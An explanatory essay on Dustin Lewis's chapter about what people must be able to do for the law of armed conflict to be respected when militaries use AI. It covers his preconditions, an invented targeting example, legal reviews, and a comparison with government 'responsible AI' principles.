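# Dustin A. Lewis's "On 'Responsible AI' in War": what people must be able to do for the law of armed conflict to be respected

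## Before 2022: the law of war and the debate the chapter entered

"On 'Responsible AI' in War" is a chapter by Dustin A. Lewis, the Research Director of Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC). It appeared in October 2022 in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis argues that existing international law presupposes that humans, not machines, carry it out. People therefore arguably need to be able to administer, discern, attribute, understand and assess any use of AI in an armed conflict. He sets out these requirements in three lists of "preconditions" that are arguably necessary for anyone to respect the law when a military uses AI. The preconditions are only arguable because his premise is an inference about what the law assumes.

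### The law underneath

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, governs conduct in wars between States and in wars that involve non-State armed groups. Some of its treaties ban particular weapons, including poisoned weapons, chemical weapons and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. There is no such ban on AI, so a military that wants to use an AI tool has to ask whether the particular use complies with more general rules. Lewis picks out four of them.

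The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only at military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive. The duty of constant care is wider and vaguer, and requires the parties to take care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks. Precautions in attack are concrete steps around a strike. For example, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that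 the civilian harm would be excessive.

Lawyers call these primary rules because they set out what a party must or must not do. The law of State responsibility consists of secondary rules, which determine when a State is responsible for breaking a primary rule and what the legal consequences are. These secondary rules apply to any obligation in international law unless States have agreed otherwise, and a parallel set exists for international organizations such as NATO.

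Lewis uses four concepts from this body of law. The first, attribution, means treating conduct as the act of a particular State. In Liivoja and Väljataga's collection *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Michael Schmitt explains that a State answers for its own organs, such as the armed forces, and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If patriotic hackers act on their own initiative, the State has generally committed no wrong. The second concept, breach, means that the conduct fell short of an obligation binding on the State. The third is circumstances that may preclude wrongfulness, such as the injured State's consent. The fourth is the consequences that follow if no such circumstance applies. The State must stop the act if it is continuing, give assurances against repetition if the situation requires them, and make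 full reparation for the injury.

In Lewis's account, the primary rules rest on these assumptions about responsibility. A ban on attacking civilians, for example, presupposes that someone can later find out whose attack it was and judge it against the ban. If software makes that impossible, the ban still stands but is much harder to enforce. The chapter therefore takes "respecting international law" to include both applying and observing the law and making it possible to hold violators responsible.

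Individuals can also be held responsible for what they do in war. The ICC Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, gives the court power to try them for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Lewis (2020) set out the stages of such a case in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. The court needs jurisdiction over the person, the crime, the territory and the period. Prosecutors must prove the material elements, meaning the prohibited conduct, such as bombarding an undefended town that is not a military objective. They must normally also prove the mental elements, intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Finally, prosecutors must establish a recognized mode of responsibility, such as committing the crime, ordering it, assisting in it,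 or failing as a commander in ways the Statute specifies. AI most obviously makes the mental elements harder to prove. Even if the harm is severe, an operator who did not know what a targeting system would do may lack the awareness that the crime requires.

### The deadlock in Geneva

By the time Lewis wrote the chapter, governments had been discussing one part of this problem for years, and the talks had stalled. From 2014 they met in Geneva to talk about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which States can add protocols on particular weapons. Supporters of a ban could cite a precedent, because an earlier expert group under the same convention had led to a protocol against permanently blinding lasers. In 2016 the member States created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and in November 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding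 principles from its work. According to these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

States agreed on little else. Lewis described the split in *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, published in Just Security in September 2020. A handful of States, including the United States, Russia, Australia and Israel, held that existing law mostly suffices and that limited autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. Russia wrote in its paper that one benefit of such weapons is that they remove operators' mistakes, including those that stem from operators' "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". Dozens of other States wanted new rules and doubted that anyone could verify the promised benefits. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty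 to secure "meaningful human control" over the weapons' critical functions (selecting and attacking targets). A sizeable middle group preferred more detailed talks and no new treaty for the time being.

Lewis traced the impasse to two disagreements. States had no shared definition of an autonomous weapon and disagreed on whether they needed one before moving on. They also differed on what existing law permits, requires and forbids. Since the group works by consensus, any member can block a result.

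Russia then stayed away from the September 2020 session, which took place partly online, and the Chilean delegate said Russia needed to be there. Russia later insisted that the session had no official status (Human Rights Watch 2021), and the dispute helped to postpone the convention's annual meeting that November. States settled on a program of work only in April 2021 and met informally in June. Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 report helped to start the campaign for a ban, found that a majority of the convention's members agreed on the need for a new treaty, but the convention required consensus, so a majority was not enough.

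### Why Lewis looked beyond weapons

Lewis had thought for some time that the focus on weapons was part of the difficulty. In August 2016, he and two Harvard colleagues proposed a different unit of analysis, the "war algorithm". In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) defined it as any algorithm that is written in computer code, takes effect through a constructed system, and is capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. They explained in the summary on the PILAC site that the technology is modular and rarely serves only as a weapon, so rules for weapons alone might miss much of it. Militaries could use similar components to guard detainees or provide medical care.

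The debate about weapons leaves out other uses of AI in war, such as in detention. IHL lets an occupying power intern a civilian only for "imperative reasons of security", whereas risk-assessment programs like those some courts use for bail and parole produce a probability. Lewis (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, doubted that anyone could easily turn the legal standard into such a score, and warned that reliable data would be even harder to gather in a war. He had similar worries about humanitarian services, where software might forecast who needs food or shelter, and might even help aid workers avoid discriminating between groups, but only with representative data on people in the war zone. At sea, an uncrewed vessel is hard to classify as a warship, because the usual treaty definition requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

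The 2022 chapter covers warfighting, detention, humanitarian services, maritime systems and logistics. The logistics example dates from the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the United States used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to schedule the transport of supplies and personnel. Much of what the chapter covers lay outside the expert group's mandate, which concerned weapons. The rules on responsibility apply to all of it, whichever side of the Geneva dispute a State is on. That largely explains why Lewis built his argument on them.

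### From war algorithms to preconditions

The Harvard authors had already outlined the legal argument in 2016. They proposed to pursue accountability through State responsibility, individual responsibility for international crimes, and "scrutiny governance", which included monitoring, codes of conduct and self-regulation by technologists. The 2022 chapter relies on State and individual responsibility and leaves codes and self-regulation almost entirely aside. In their 2016 conclusion on the PILAC site, the Harvard authors conceded that States and individuals seldom incur responsibility in practice, and noted that parties to the Geneva Conventions had recently failed to create a new forum on compliance. They also left open whether algorithms would ever be capable of the value judgments in IHL, such as presuming in case of doubt that a person is a civilian, or finding that expected harm is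 excessive.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a State that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) published on its blog Lewis's list of 16 elements that lawyers conducting these reviews might consider when AI is involved. The first is "legal agency", or whether humans would remain the legal agents when the weapon is in use, and the second is attributability. Others include reconstructability, the capacity to piece together afterwards what the system did and who set it up; "normative inversion", the danger that software treats everyone as a target by default and so reverses the presumption of civilian status; and reserving value judgments to humans. Lewis did not claim that the law requires reviewers to check any of these elements,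 and he said that their order implied no ranking.

Lewis's 2020 *Moscow Journal* article set out a method. He took a legal rule, asked what must be possible for anyone to apply it, and listed each answer as a "specific attribute" of the use of AI. He derived six attributes from the principle of distinction. Civilians, combatants, civilian objects and military objectives must each be discernible, it must be possible to tell who and what is protected from who and what may be targeted, and the party must be able to direct its operations only against military objectives. He derived ten more from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. He anticipated the complaint that this does nothing for States that want new law, and replied that it was disputed whether their proposals said precisely what a new obligation would entail. He added that a full list of what existing law already demands would help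 both camps.

Lewis did not carry two features of the 2020 article into the later chapters. First, he suggested in the article that a use of AI lacking one of the attributes may arguably be impermissible for that reason. In the chapters he is more cautious, and says only that a missing precondition may rule out something integral to applying or respecting the law. Second, he treated it as unsettled in the article how far people may rely on AI for the evaluative judgments themselves.

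A year later, in his contribution to the Liivoja and Väljataga volume, Lewis started from a premise that bears directly on that question, namely that existing law reserves its exercise and implementation solely to humans. The contribution concerns autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning software whose operators give it instructions in advance and then have little or no interaction with it during an operation. To support the premise, he cites a Swiss paper of 2016, according to which the drafters of the Geneva Conventions had States and individual humans in mind as agents, and the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, according to which it is persons who must comply with the law of war. These are respectable authorities, but they represent only two governments. Placing the duties on persons also does not settle how much of the work a person may hand to a machine.

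The 2021 text already contains the 2022 chapter's three lists, with the same eight, six and five items and much of the same wording. In 2021 Lewis called the preconditions "by and large generic" and suggested that they might suit other complex systems. He acted on this in 2022 by applying them to AI-related tools and techniques instead of autonomous cyber capabilities, and he narrowed the setting to armed conflict. He also added the primer on IHL, the account of the Geneva talks and a passage on military secrecy. He replaced "satisfactory application" of international law with "respecting" it, but kept nearly the same definition. The people who apply international criminal law already had their own section in 2021, and in 2022 he also made them a third category of actors.

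Lewis also made one small but more substantive change. In 2021 he wrote that the exercise and implementation of the law may not rest, even partly, with artificial agents. In the corresponding sentences of 2022, he added "primary" before "exercise and implementation". This seems to allow machines a supporting role, though he does not say how large.

When Lewis moved from cyber capabilities to AI, he also had to say what AI is, because no treaty on armed conflict defines it. He reused the broad description from his 2019 post, which draws on the computer scientist Barbara Grosz. It says that researchers in AI science develop computational understandings of intelligent behavior. They work out cognitive structures and processes, design ways to represent and reason about things, and build models, algorithms or systems that embody the result. Their methods may use logic, probability or statistical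 learning from data. The description covers both a transport scheduler from 1991 and a modern image classifier. That breadth suits an argument about what people must be able to do under the law whatever tool they use, but it also means that the lists give little guidance on how hard any particular tool is to understand.

Lewis acknowledges that he worked mainly from English-language materials. This limits his claim about what international law presupposes, because that law comes from the treaties and practice of States in many languages. He also acknowledges that he describes the preconditions only in general terms, and that a closer look at a particular actor, conflict or technology might reveal more of them, perhaps many more.

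## 2022: what the chapter says people must be able to do

*On 'Responsible AI' in War* (Lewis, 2022) lists separate preconditions for each of three groups. The first group acts for the State or international organization that uses the AI, and includes software engineers, operators, commanders and legal advisers. The second consists of outsiders who may want to hold that State or organization to the law, such as another State's lawyers or the judges of an international court. The third applies criminal law to individuals, and Lewis uses the International Criminal Court as his model for it.

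Lewis states the preconditions in general terms, so an invented case helps to show what they involve. Suppose State A runs an image-recognition model on drone footage of a road behind enemy lines. The model flags vehicles it classifies as military, and an officer decides which to attack. One strike hits a truck full of people fleeing the fighting and kills twelve civilians. State B, their home country, complains, and the ICC's prosecutor opens an inquiry.

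### Eight preconditions for the State that uses the AI

Lewis's first list would apply to State A's people as follows:

1. Humans exercise and implement the law on State A's behalf. The model does not.
2. They sufficiently understand the model's technical performance and effects in the specific circumstances. They also understand the socio-technical system around it, which here includes the drone's camera, the training images and the officer's procedures.
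3. They work out which law binds State A, including the treaties it has joined and customary law.
4. Before the use, they assess whether it would comply with that law in the conditions they expect. Only a use that passes may go ahead, and only under the conditions on which it passed.
5. Before and during the use, they impose whatever limits or prohibitions the law requires.
6. Afterwards, they assess whether the use complied. They need to find out who did what, in which conditions, and whether the system performed as they had anticipated.
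7. If they suspect a violation, they examine attribution, breach and any circumstance that might preclude wrongfulness.
8. If State A is responsible, they help to make it answer for the breach, for example by ending the conduct and paying reparation.

Lewis writes that the lack of any one of these may preclude something integral to respect for the law. State A could meet all eight and still break the law, for instance if its commander misjudged proportionality.

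### Why a good test score is not enough

The second precondition requires more than laboratory test results, because the share of the model's flags that are right also depends on what proportion of the vehicles on the road are military. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model detects 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a road near the front where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 450 of those and 25 civilian vehicles, so about 95% of its flags are right (450 of 475). On a quieter road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so only about 27% of its flags are right (18 of 67).

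The error rates are the same on both roads, but the share of flags that are correct depends on *p*, the share of vehicles that are military. That share of correct flags is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)), which drops below one half when fewer than about one vehicle in 19 is military. A commander who had read only the test report would not know this about the quieter road.

Suppose State A starts using the model on the busy road, and the enemy's forces withdraw two days later, leaving only fleeing civilians on the road. The software hasn't changed, but the share of its flags that are wrong rises from about 5% to about 73%. An officer might still take the results for good news, because the model now flags 67 vehicles in every 1,000 instead of 475. Under the fifth precondition, people arguably need to work out the limits again if conditions materially change after the use begins. State A's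 commander might require a second source before any attack, move the model to another road or turn it off.

Lewis says people may need to be able to monitor, suspend or cancel the use only to the extent, if any, that the law requires it. His example is the duty under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to cancel or suspend an attack. He does not say that a human must watch the system at all times, but somebody has to be able to notice that conditions have changed. An engineer who knew both error rates could work back from 67 flags to roughly 20 military vehicles, whereas an officer who saw only the flags might notice nothing. The fifth precondition therefore depends heavily on the second.

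Even on the busy road, the 95% figure is not enough to answer the legal question, because it does not show who is standing near the vehicle or whether the harm to them would be excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that States may come to treat probabilistic outputs like this one as legal assessments, and that the protection of civilians may decline.

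### What outsiders and the court need

Lewis's other two lists concern people who come to the strike from outside.

| | Outsiders, such as State B's lawyers | People at the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans exercise and implement the law | Humans exercise and implement the law |
| 2 | Discern that the use of AI took place | Discern conduct ascribable to an individual |
| 3 | Attribute it to State A | Determine whether the court has jurisdiction |
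| 4 | Discern which law binds State A | Adjudicate whether the individual is criminally responsible |
| 5 | Assess possible violations | Facilitate responsibility, including penalties |
| 6 | Facilitate State A's responsibility, through courts or private diplomacy | |

In these lists Lewis adds a condition that he does not spell out in the first list. The strike itself must be "susceptible to" being discerned, attributed and assessed by State B's lawyers. Even skilled lawyers cannot do this if State A kept no record of which version of the model ran, what it flagged and who approved the attack. State A's engineers and commanders therefore largely determine whether State B can meet its preconditions, mostly before the strike, when they decide what the system will record.

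The same condition applies to remedies. Outsiders must be able to tell whether the conduct is continuing and what injury it caused, and State A must be able to offer assurances of non-repetition. It can hardly do so credibly for the truck strike if nobody can find out why the strike went wrong.

At the ICC, the evidence must also show what a person knew. Prosecutors would have some evidence of awareness if the commander had seen the 27% figure and still ordered attacks on flags alone, but much less if nobody in State A had worked out the figure. Lewis does not draw the connection, but a failure by State A to understand its system can also weaken the criminal case, and a commander who knows less about the system may be harder to convict.

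"Susceptible to" is also ambiguous. If State A keeps a perfect log of a strike but classifies it, the strike is traceable in principle, but State B cannot trace it. Lewis requires that uninvolved humans be able to assess the conduct, which suggests that access matters, but he cites no rule obliging a State to keep such a log or hand it over.

### The double black box

Lewis gives a reason to doubt that outsiders will get the information they need. He describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technology that is already opaque. Armed forces rarely disclose how they configure their sensors, data and algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which measurable features stand in for a legal category. For example, State A's model might in effect treat any column of olive-green trucks as military. State B would want to know that, but according to Lewis, parties usually offer at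 most a general assurance that their people respect the rules.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has since developed the idea in a book about the United States. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay written ahead of the book, she argues that even the officials who make national security decisions cannot fully understand how an AI system reached its recommendation. If so, the problem also affects Lewis's second precondition, because even people with access to the secret information may not understand the tool.

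*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from Deeks's 2025 book, explains how this hampers government lawyers. They will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it, and they cannot find out which factors it weighs as easily as they could with a human policymaker. Influence shifts to engineers, who may have no legal training. Deeks notes that such mistakes also happen without AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misdescribed the National Security Agency's surveillance tools to the court that oversees such surveillance because it misunderstood how they worked.

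She also predicts "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard for observers to know whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a drone strike, and AI adds uncertainty about who is responsible for an algorithm's error. In Lewis's terms, uncertainty about which agency acted matters less for State responsibility than it might seem, since both are organs of the United States, but it matters a great deal for a criminal court, which must identify a particular person.

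Deeks looks mainly to domestic checks, such as a framework statute, reports to Congress and review by executive lawyers. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out that existing reporting duties depend on there being separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports command may run continuously. She is more hopeful about declassification, because the United States has already published redacted court opinions about surveillance programs that it had long kept hidden. State B would benefit only indirectly from any of this. Deeks also counts foreign allies as a possible check, because they see some of the tools and can withhold cooperation, but State B is unlikely to have that leverage.

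### Human opacity and machine records

A fair objection is that human decisions in war are opaque too. An officer who identifies a truck through binoculars cannot fully explain why he chose it, and he may misremember or lie about his reasons. Software can record every image, score and approval as it happens. State A's log might show that the model flagged the truck at 14:02 and that the officer approved the strike eight seconds later, which is probably more than an investigator would learn from anyone's memory.

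Lewis can accept most of this. He does not compare AI with unaided humans or claim that AI makes accountability impossible, and a well-logged system might meet his preconditions more easily than an unrecorded human decision. In his 2019 list for the ICRC, he suggested that reconstructability could be tested by whether a judicial body could scrutinize the use. Others have since asked for similar things. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) want developers to build in explainability and auditability from the design stage. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, wants rules that require States to make AI targeting traceable.

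The objection is weaker on explanation and secrecy. A log of inputs and outputs does not explain why the model classified this truck as a military vehicle. Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about a lecture by Deeks, replies that developers can build systems that people can ask for reasons. But an investigator would still have to check that the stated reason was the one that produced the flag. The log also belongs to State A, so better records would help State A's own lawyers a good deal, but they would help State B only if State A or a court released them.

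### What the preconditions rest on

Lewis's footnotes show that some preconditions have much firmer legal support than others. The ICC list has the firmest support, as he cites articles of the ICC Statute for jurisdiction, the elements of crimes, the modes of responsibility and penalties. He cites the draft articles on responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, for the consequences of a breach and the circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. Article 57(2)(b) supports the fifth precondition, at least for monitoring and cancellation.

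The second precondition has no comparable legal rule behind it. Its footnote cites technical and social research, including Jenna Burrell's article on why machine-learning algorithms are hard to understand and Madeleine Elish's history of US drone operations. These works help to explain why understanding is difficult, but they do not establish a legal duty to understand. Lewis also sets no threshold for "sufficient", so it is unclear whether State A's commander must know that flags become less reliable as military vehicles become rarer, that the figure is 27%, or how the network tells a tank from a tractor. The first at least seems necessary, because Lewis asks for a grasp of how the system's dependencies interact with the circumstances. The rule of proportionality might be a better foundation for the precondition, since an attacker who has no idea how reliable a flag is on this road can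 hardly form a sound expectation of civilian harm. On that reading, people understand enough when they can do what the particular rule requires of them.

In the first list, the third and sixth preconditions have no footnotes. The third hardly needs one, because nobody can apply the law without first identifying it. The sixth is less obvious, because it would require State A's people to assess the legality of each use afterwards, even if nobody suspects a violation.

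Lewis gives no separate list for non-state armed groups, although he recognizes that they can be parties to a conflict and can breach IHL. If such a group had run the model, only the ICC list would clearly cover the case, through its individual members. He does not explain the omission, but the responsibility rules he builds on were written for States and international organizations. The gap is large because every non-international armed conflict involves at least one such group.

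### Legal reviews since 2022

For the fourth precondition, Lewis cites two 2019 posts about legal reviews of weapons, his own and one by Netta Goussac on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires these reviews for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lewis's precondition is broader because he wants people to assess every planned use of an AI tool in its expected circumstances, even a use in logistics.

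State A's model would probably need a review even though an officer makes the final decision. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a decision-support system is a means of warfare if it informs targeting. He includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and structures to attack. But few States seem to do such reviews. Over 170 are party to the Protocol, and he cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States, which is not a party, reviews them as a matter of policy. States also tend to keep the results secret, which puts the review itself inside the double black box. Some governments have become more open about how they do reviews. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), government experts presented their national practices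 at a meeting in Geneva in March 2025, the third in a series that began in Sydney in 2023.

Buchan also supports the second precondition. He argues that reviewers need a good grasp of the technology because a strong test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". If the technical experts cannot satisfy them, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to predictable environments or reject it. Reviewers also cannot simply trust the manufacturer. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) found that the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Anthropic hardly mention IHL, and urge States to keep their own capacity to verify suppliers' claims.

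Lawyers disagree about when a State must repeat a review. Buchan thinks a State must do so if the system changes materially or the State's legal obligations change, but need not review the system continuously. Australia's official guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their life. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), borrow a test from cyber weapons, under which a change triggers a review if it is significant, but not if it is minor and does not alter operational effects. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that a single review before deployment is enough for systems that keep learning. They also warn of "intention creep", citing Project Maven, a US video analysis tool that operators later repurposed for targeting.

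A test that looks only for changes in the software would miss the problem in the invented case. State A's model is identical on both roads, yet most of its flags become wrong. Buchan's partial answer is that reviewers can attach conditions to their approval. He imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed in bad weather, and suggests that reviewers give commanders a checklist. A checklist for State A's model would have to include the expected share of vehicles that are military, and someone would have to keep that estimate up to date.

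A legal review can supply much of what the fourth precondition requires, but a legal adviser still has to assess the particular operation. Assaad and Dorsey make a similar point about Gaza. They think Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal review, and that the problem was mainly how the military used them. As Vestner and Borgesano describe it, Germany's practice with cyber tools comes closer to what Lewis asks for, because it combines legal review with operational planning and the duty to take precautions. In April 2026 Lewis took part in an ICRC expert exchange in Kyiv, where, according to HLS PILAC, participants discussed how reviews can remain effective when militaries continually update systems.

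## 2022 to 2026: "responsible AI" in military policy compared with the chapter

Lewis keeps "responsible AI" in quotation marks throughout the chapter and comments on its legal status only in the conclusion, where he writes that it is "not a term of art in international law, at least not yet". No treaty defines it, though treaties do define terms such as "military objective". A government that calls its AI responsible is therefore not making any particular legal claim.

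Two earlier passages add to this remark. In his overview of the law, Lewis describes international law as the only binding framework that States have agreed on for conduct in armed conflict, and distinguishes it from national law, corporate codes of conduct and ethics policies. He also says, when discussing military secrecy, that parties to conflicts offer little more than general assurances. Together, these passages suggest that a military could publish admirable principles and leave outsiders no better able to judge its conduct. The criticism is mild, and Lewis never states it outright or criticizes any government's principles by name.

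Lewis would keep the phrase "responsible AI" but give it some legal content. He suggests that anyone defining responsible AI for war ought to take the preconditions into account. He thinks a legal framing may help with part of the discussion, which leaves room for ethics. The principles governments have adopted can be tested against that proposal.

### The first lists of principles

In 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. NATO followed in 2021 with six "Principles of Responsible Use", which largely match the American ones but put lawfulness first. Liivoja (2025) compared these lists with several later ones in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International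 Law*. He had co-edited the 2021 book in which Lewis first published his three lists of preconditions. Liivoja found that the word "ethical" in the principles does not seem to refer to any coherent ethical theory, and that some of the principles are closer to prudence than to ethics.

States began using the phrase in diplomacy in 2023. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague that February, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. Fifty-eight States endorsed the first summit's Call to Action and 63 the second's Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint calls for military AI to be "ethical and human-centric" but, as Liivoja points out, does not explain what that means.

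At the Hague summit, the United States unveiled its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It is not legally binding. By November 1, 2023, 32 States had endorsed it, and a year later roughly 60 had. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each of its paragraphs in a paper of the same title. Both work on these questions for the US military, and Steene helped develop the declaration. They explain that it covers everything from weapons and intelligence to payroll and promotions, so its scope is about as wide as that of Lewis's chapter.

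### The Declaration's measures and Lewis's preconditions

The Declaration lists ten measures, lettered A to J. The table pairs each with the closest of the eight preconditions for the State that uses the AI.

| Measure | Closest precondition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A. Militaries adopt and implement the principles | None | Concerns the Declaration itself |
| B. States take steps such as legal reviews to keep use lawful | 3 (identify the law), 4 (assess legality beforehand) | Does not ask for an assessment of each planned use |
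| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | 1 (humans carry out the law) | Covers development and deployment, but not use |
| D. States reduce unintended bias | 2 (understand the system), loosely | Aims to improve the system, not people's grasp of it |
| E. Personnel take appropriate care | 5 (impose legal limits), loosely | Does not say which limits |
| F. Defense personnel can audit how developers built the system | 2, 6 (assess legality afterwards) | Covers development records, not records of use |
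| G. Users and approvers have enough training to understand the system | 2 | Very close |
| H. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses | 4, 5 | The limits come from the design, not from the law |
| I. States test systems throughout their life | 2, 5 | Tests safety and effectiveness, not legality |
| J. People can detect unintended consequences and deactivate the system | 5 | Responds to unintended behavior, lawful or not |

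Measure G is the closest match. Its drafters ask that people "sufficiently understand" a system's capabilities and limitations, which is nearly Lewis's wording. Like Lewis, they set no threshold, but they do state a purpose that trainers can aim for. People should understand enough to make judgments that fit the context and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

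The other measures would have helped to different degrees in the invented truck strike. Measure H could have prevented the strike if State A had defined the use narrowly, as flagging vehicles on roads with heavy military traffic, where most flags were right. Measure J would have helped less. The model's error rates never changed, so an officer watching for a malfunction would have seen none. The measure also includes detecting unintended consequences, such as the twelve civilian deaths, but these could be detected only after the strike.

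The Declaration offers little guidance on what to do after a strike. Its preamble says that military AI needs to be accountable, including through use within a responsible human chain of command. Steene and Jenks add that a system for reporting violations could count as one of the steps under measure B. But none of the ten measures calls for State A to determine whether the strike was its own act and broke the law (the seventh precondition), or to stop and make reparation if it did (the eighth). The Declaration leaves State A's existing obligations under the law of State responsibility unchanged, but doesn't help State A's people meet them.

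The Declaration provides almost nothing for outsiders such as State B's lawyers. Measure F makes the development process auditable only by a State's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks say plainly that the drafters did not intend to give anyone else access. Because the measure covers data sources and design procedures, State A could satisfy it without a log of the strike. Endorsing States promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each State decides what is appropriate. State B might learn that State A trains its officers, but not what the model flagged that afternoon. The Declaration does not mention courts.

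It therefore covers much of what Lewis asks for before and during a use of AI, but very little of what he asks for afterwards. This is a serious gap by his standard, because he counts holding violators responsible as part of respecting the law.

### What defenders say for principles

Defenders of the Declaration could reply that it was never meant to do what a court does. Steene and Jenks call it a first step, and US officials described it as the start of a process that would produce strong international norms. There are also reasons for its qualifiers. Testing should be "appropriate", for instance, because a payroll program doesn't need as much scrutiny as a targeting system.

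Their best argument is that principles can reach decisions made before a conflict begins. IHL mostly regulates what people do during a conflict, and by then engineers have already chosen the training data and decided what the system will record. The main exception is the duty to review new weapons, but that duty does not bind a private company developing a product on its own initiative. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a Global Commission that the Netherlands launched at the first REAIM summit, bases its whole approach on this point. It recommends that militaries and companies build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it. Doing so would also help State B trace the truck strike.

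The Commission is also more specific about law than the Declaration. It asks for detailed translations of legal and ethical principles that identify unlawful uses of AI, and for national mechanisms to monitor compliance. It recommends a legally binding commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but accepts national policy declarations, which would normally bind States less firmly than a treaty, as one way to pursue this. One of its principles, that engineers must design AI so that "ultimate responsibility" for critical decisions remains with human operators, is less convincing from Lewis's point of view. Engineers can preserve the information and choices that people need, but the law determines who is responsible, and that may be the State or a commander as well as the operator.

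Principles can also cover harms that the law does not. Liivoja gives the example of a system that tends to cause friendly fire. No rule of IHL protects soldiers from their own side's weapons, but such a system would plainly fail a test of governability. The British principle of human-centricity also covers the loss of skills among soldiers who rely on AI, even when nothing unlawful results. Under Measure B of the Declaration, States should consider using AI to protect civilians better, and Steene and Jenks read this as going beyond what the law requires.

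A declaration sponsored by Washington at least engages a leading military power, which might not join a treaty. The United States opposed a binding instrument in the Geneva weapons talks, but it did not object to legal detail as such. In May 2023 it and six other States proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons that covered distinction, proportionality, precautions and accountability, according to the American Journal of International Law's note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), but the group negotiating in Geneva did not adopt them.

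### Where law and ethics blur

Liivoja accepts many of these benefits but argues that the lists can fail to distinguish between a legal duty, the means people need to fulfil it, and what is merely prudent. He gives the example of traceability. Perhaps no rule of international law strictly requires a military to trace its AI's processes, but doing so could greatly help it comply with the law and establish accountability after a mishap. If a government lists traceability beside lawfulness, readers cannot tell which of the two it is legally required to provide.

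Liivoja's discussion of understanding gives Lewis's second precondition some legal support. Liivoja doubts that anyone can take constant care to spare civilians without grasping how a system might affect them, although IHL does not require a soldier to know the physics of projectiles. Attackers must also be able to compare the available means of attack to fulfill their duty to choose those that minimize civilian harm.

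One could apply Liivoja's distinction to Lewis too, because his list of eight preconditions also mixes duties with means of carrying them out. The fifth, imposing the limits that the law requires, and the eighth, which includes ending a breach and repairing the harm, largely restate duties that States already have. Most of the others describe means. Lewis is more careful than the policy documents, though, because he presents every precondition as only arguably necessary for respecting the law.

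Liivoja also warns against copying the principles' labels into a new legal instrument as "a list of '-ilities'". He notes that none of the documents he compared treats predictability as a principle, although delegates in Geneva often discuss it and the ICRC has proposed it as a test for acceptable autonomous weapons.

In the United Kingdom, ethical guidance on military AI is much more detailed than legal guidance. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, examined JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI. Its section on legal and ethical considerations has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The directive also tells companies to get their own legal advice on the framework that applies to developing their products. Sari and Evans reply that a company can do that for its own obligations, but cannot decide what the law of armed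 conflict requires of the United Kingdom. Most of the country's AI firms are small, and many have no lawyer on staff.

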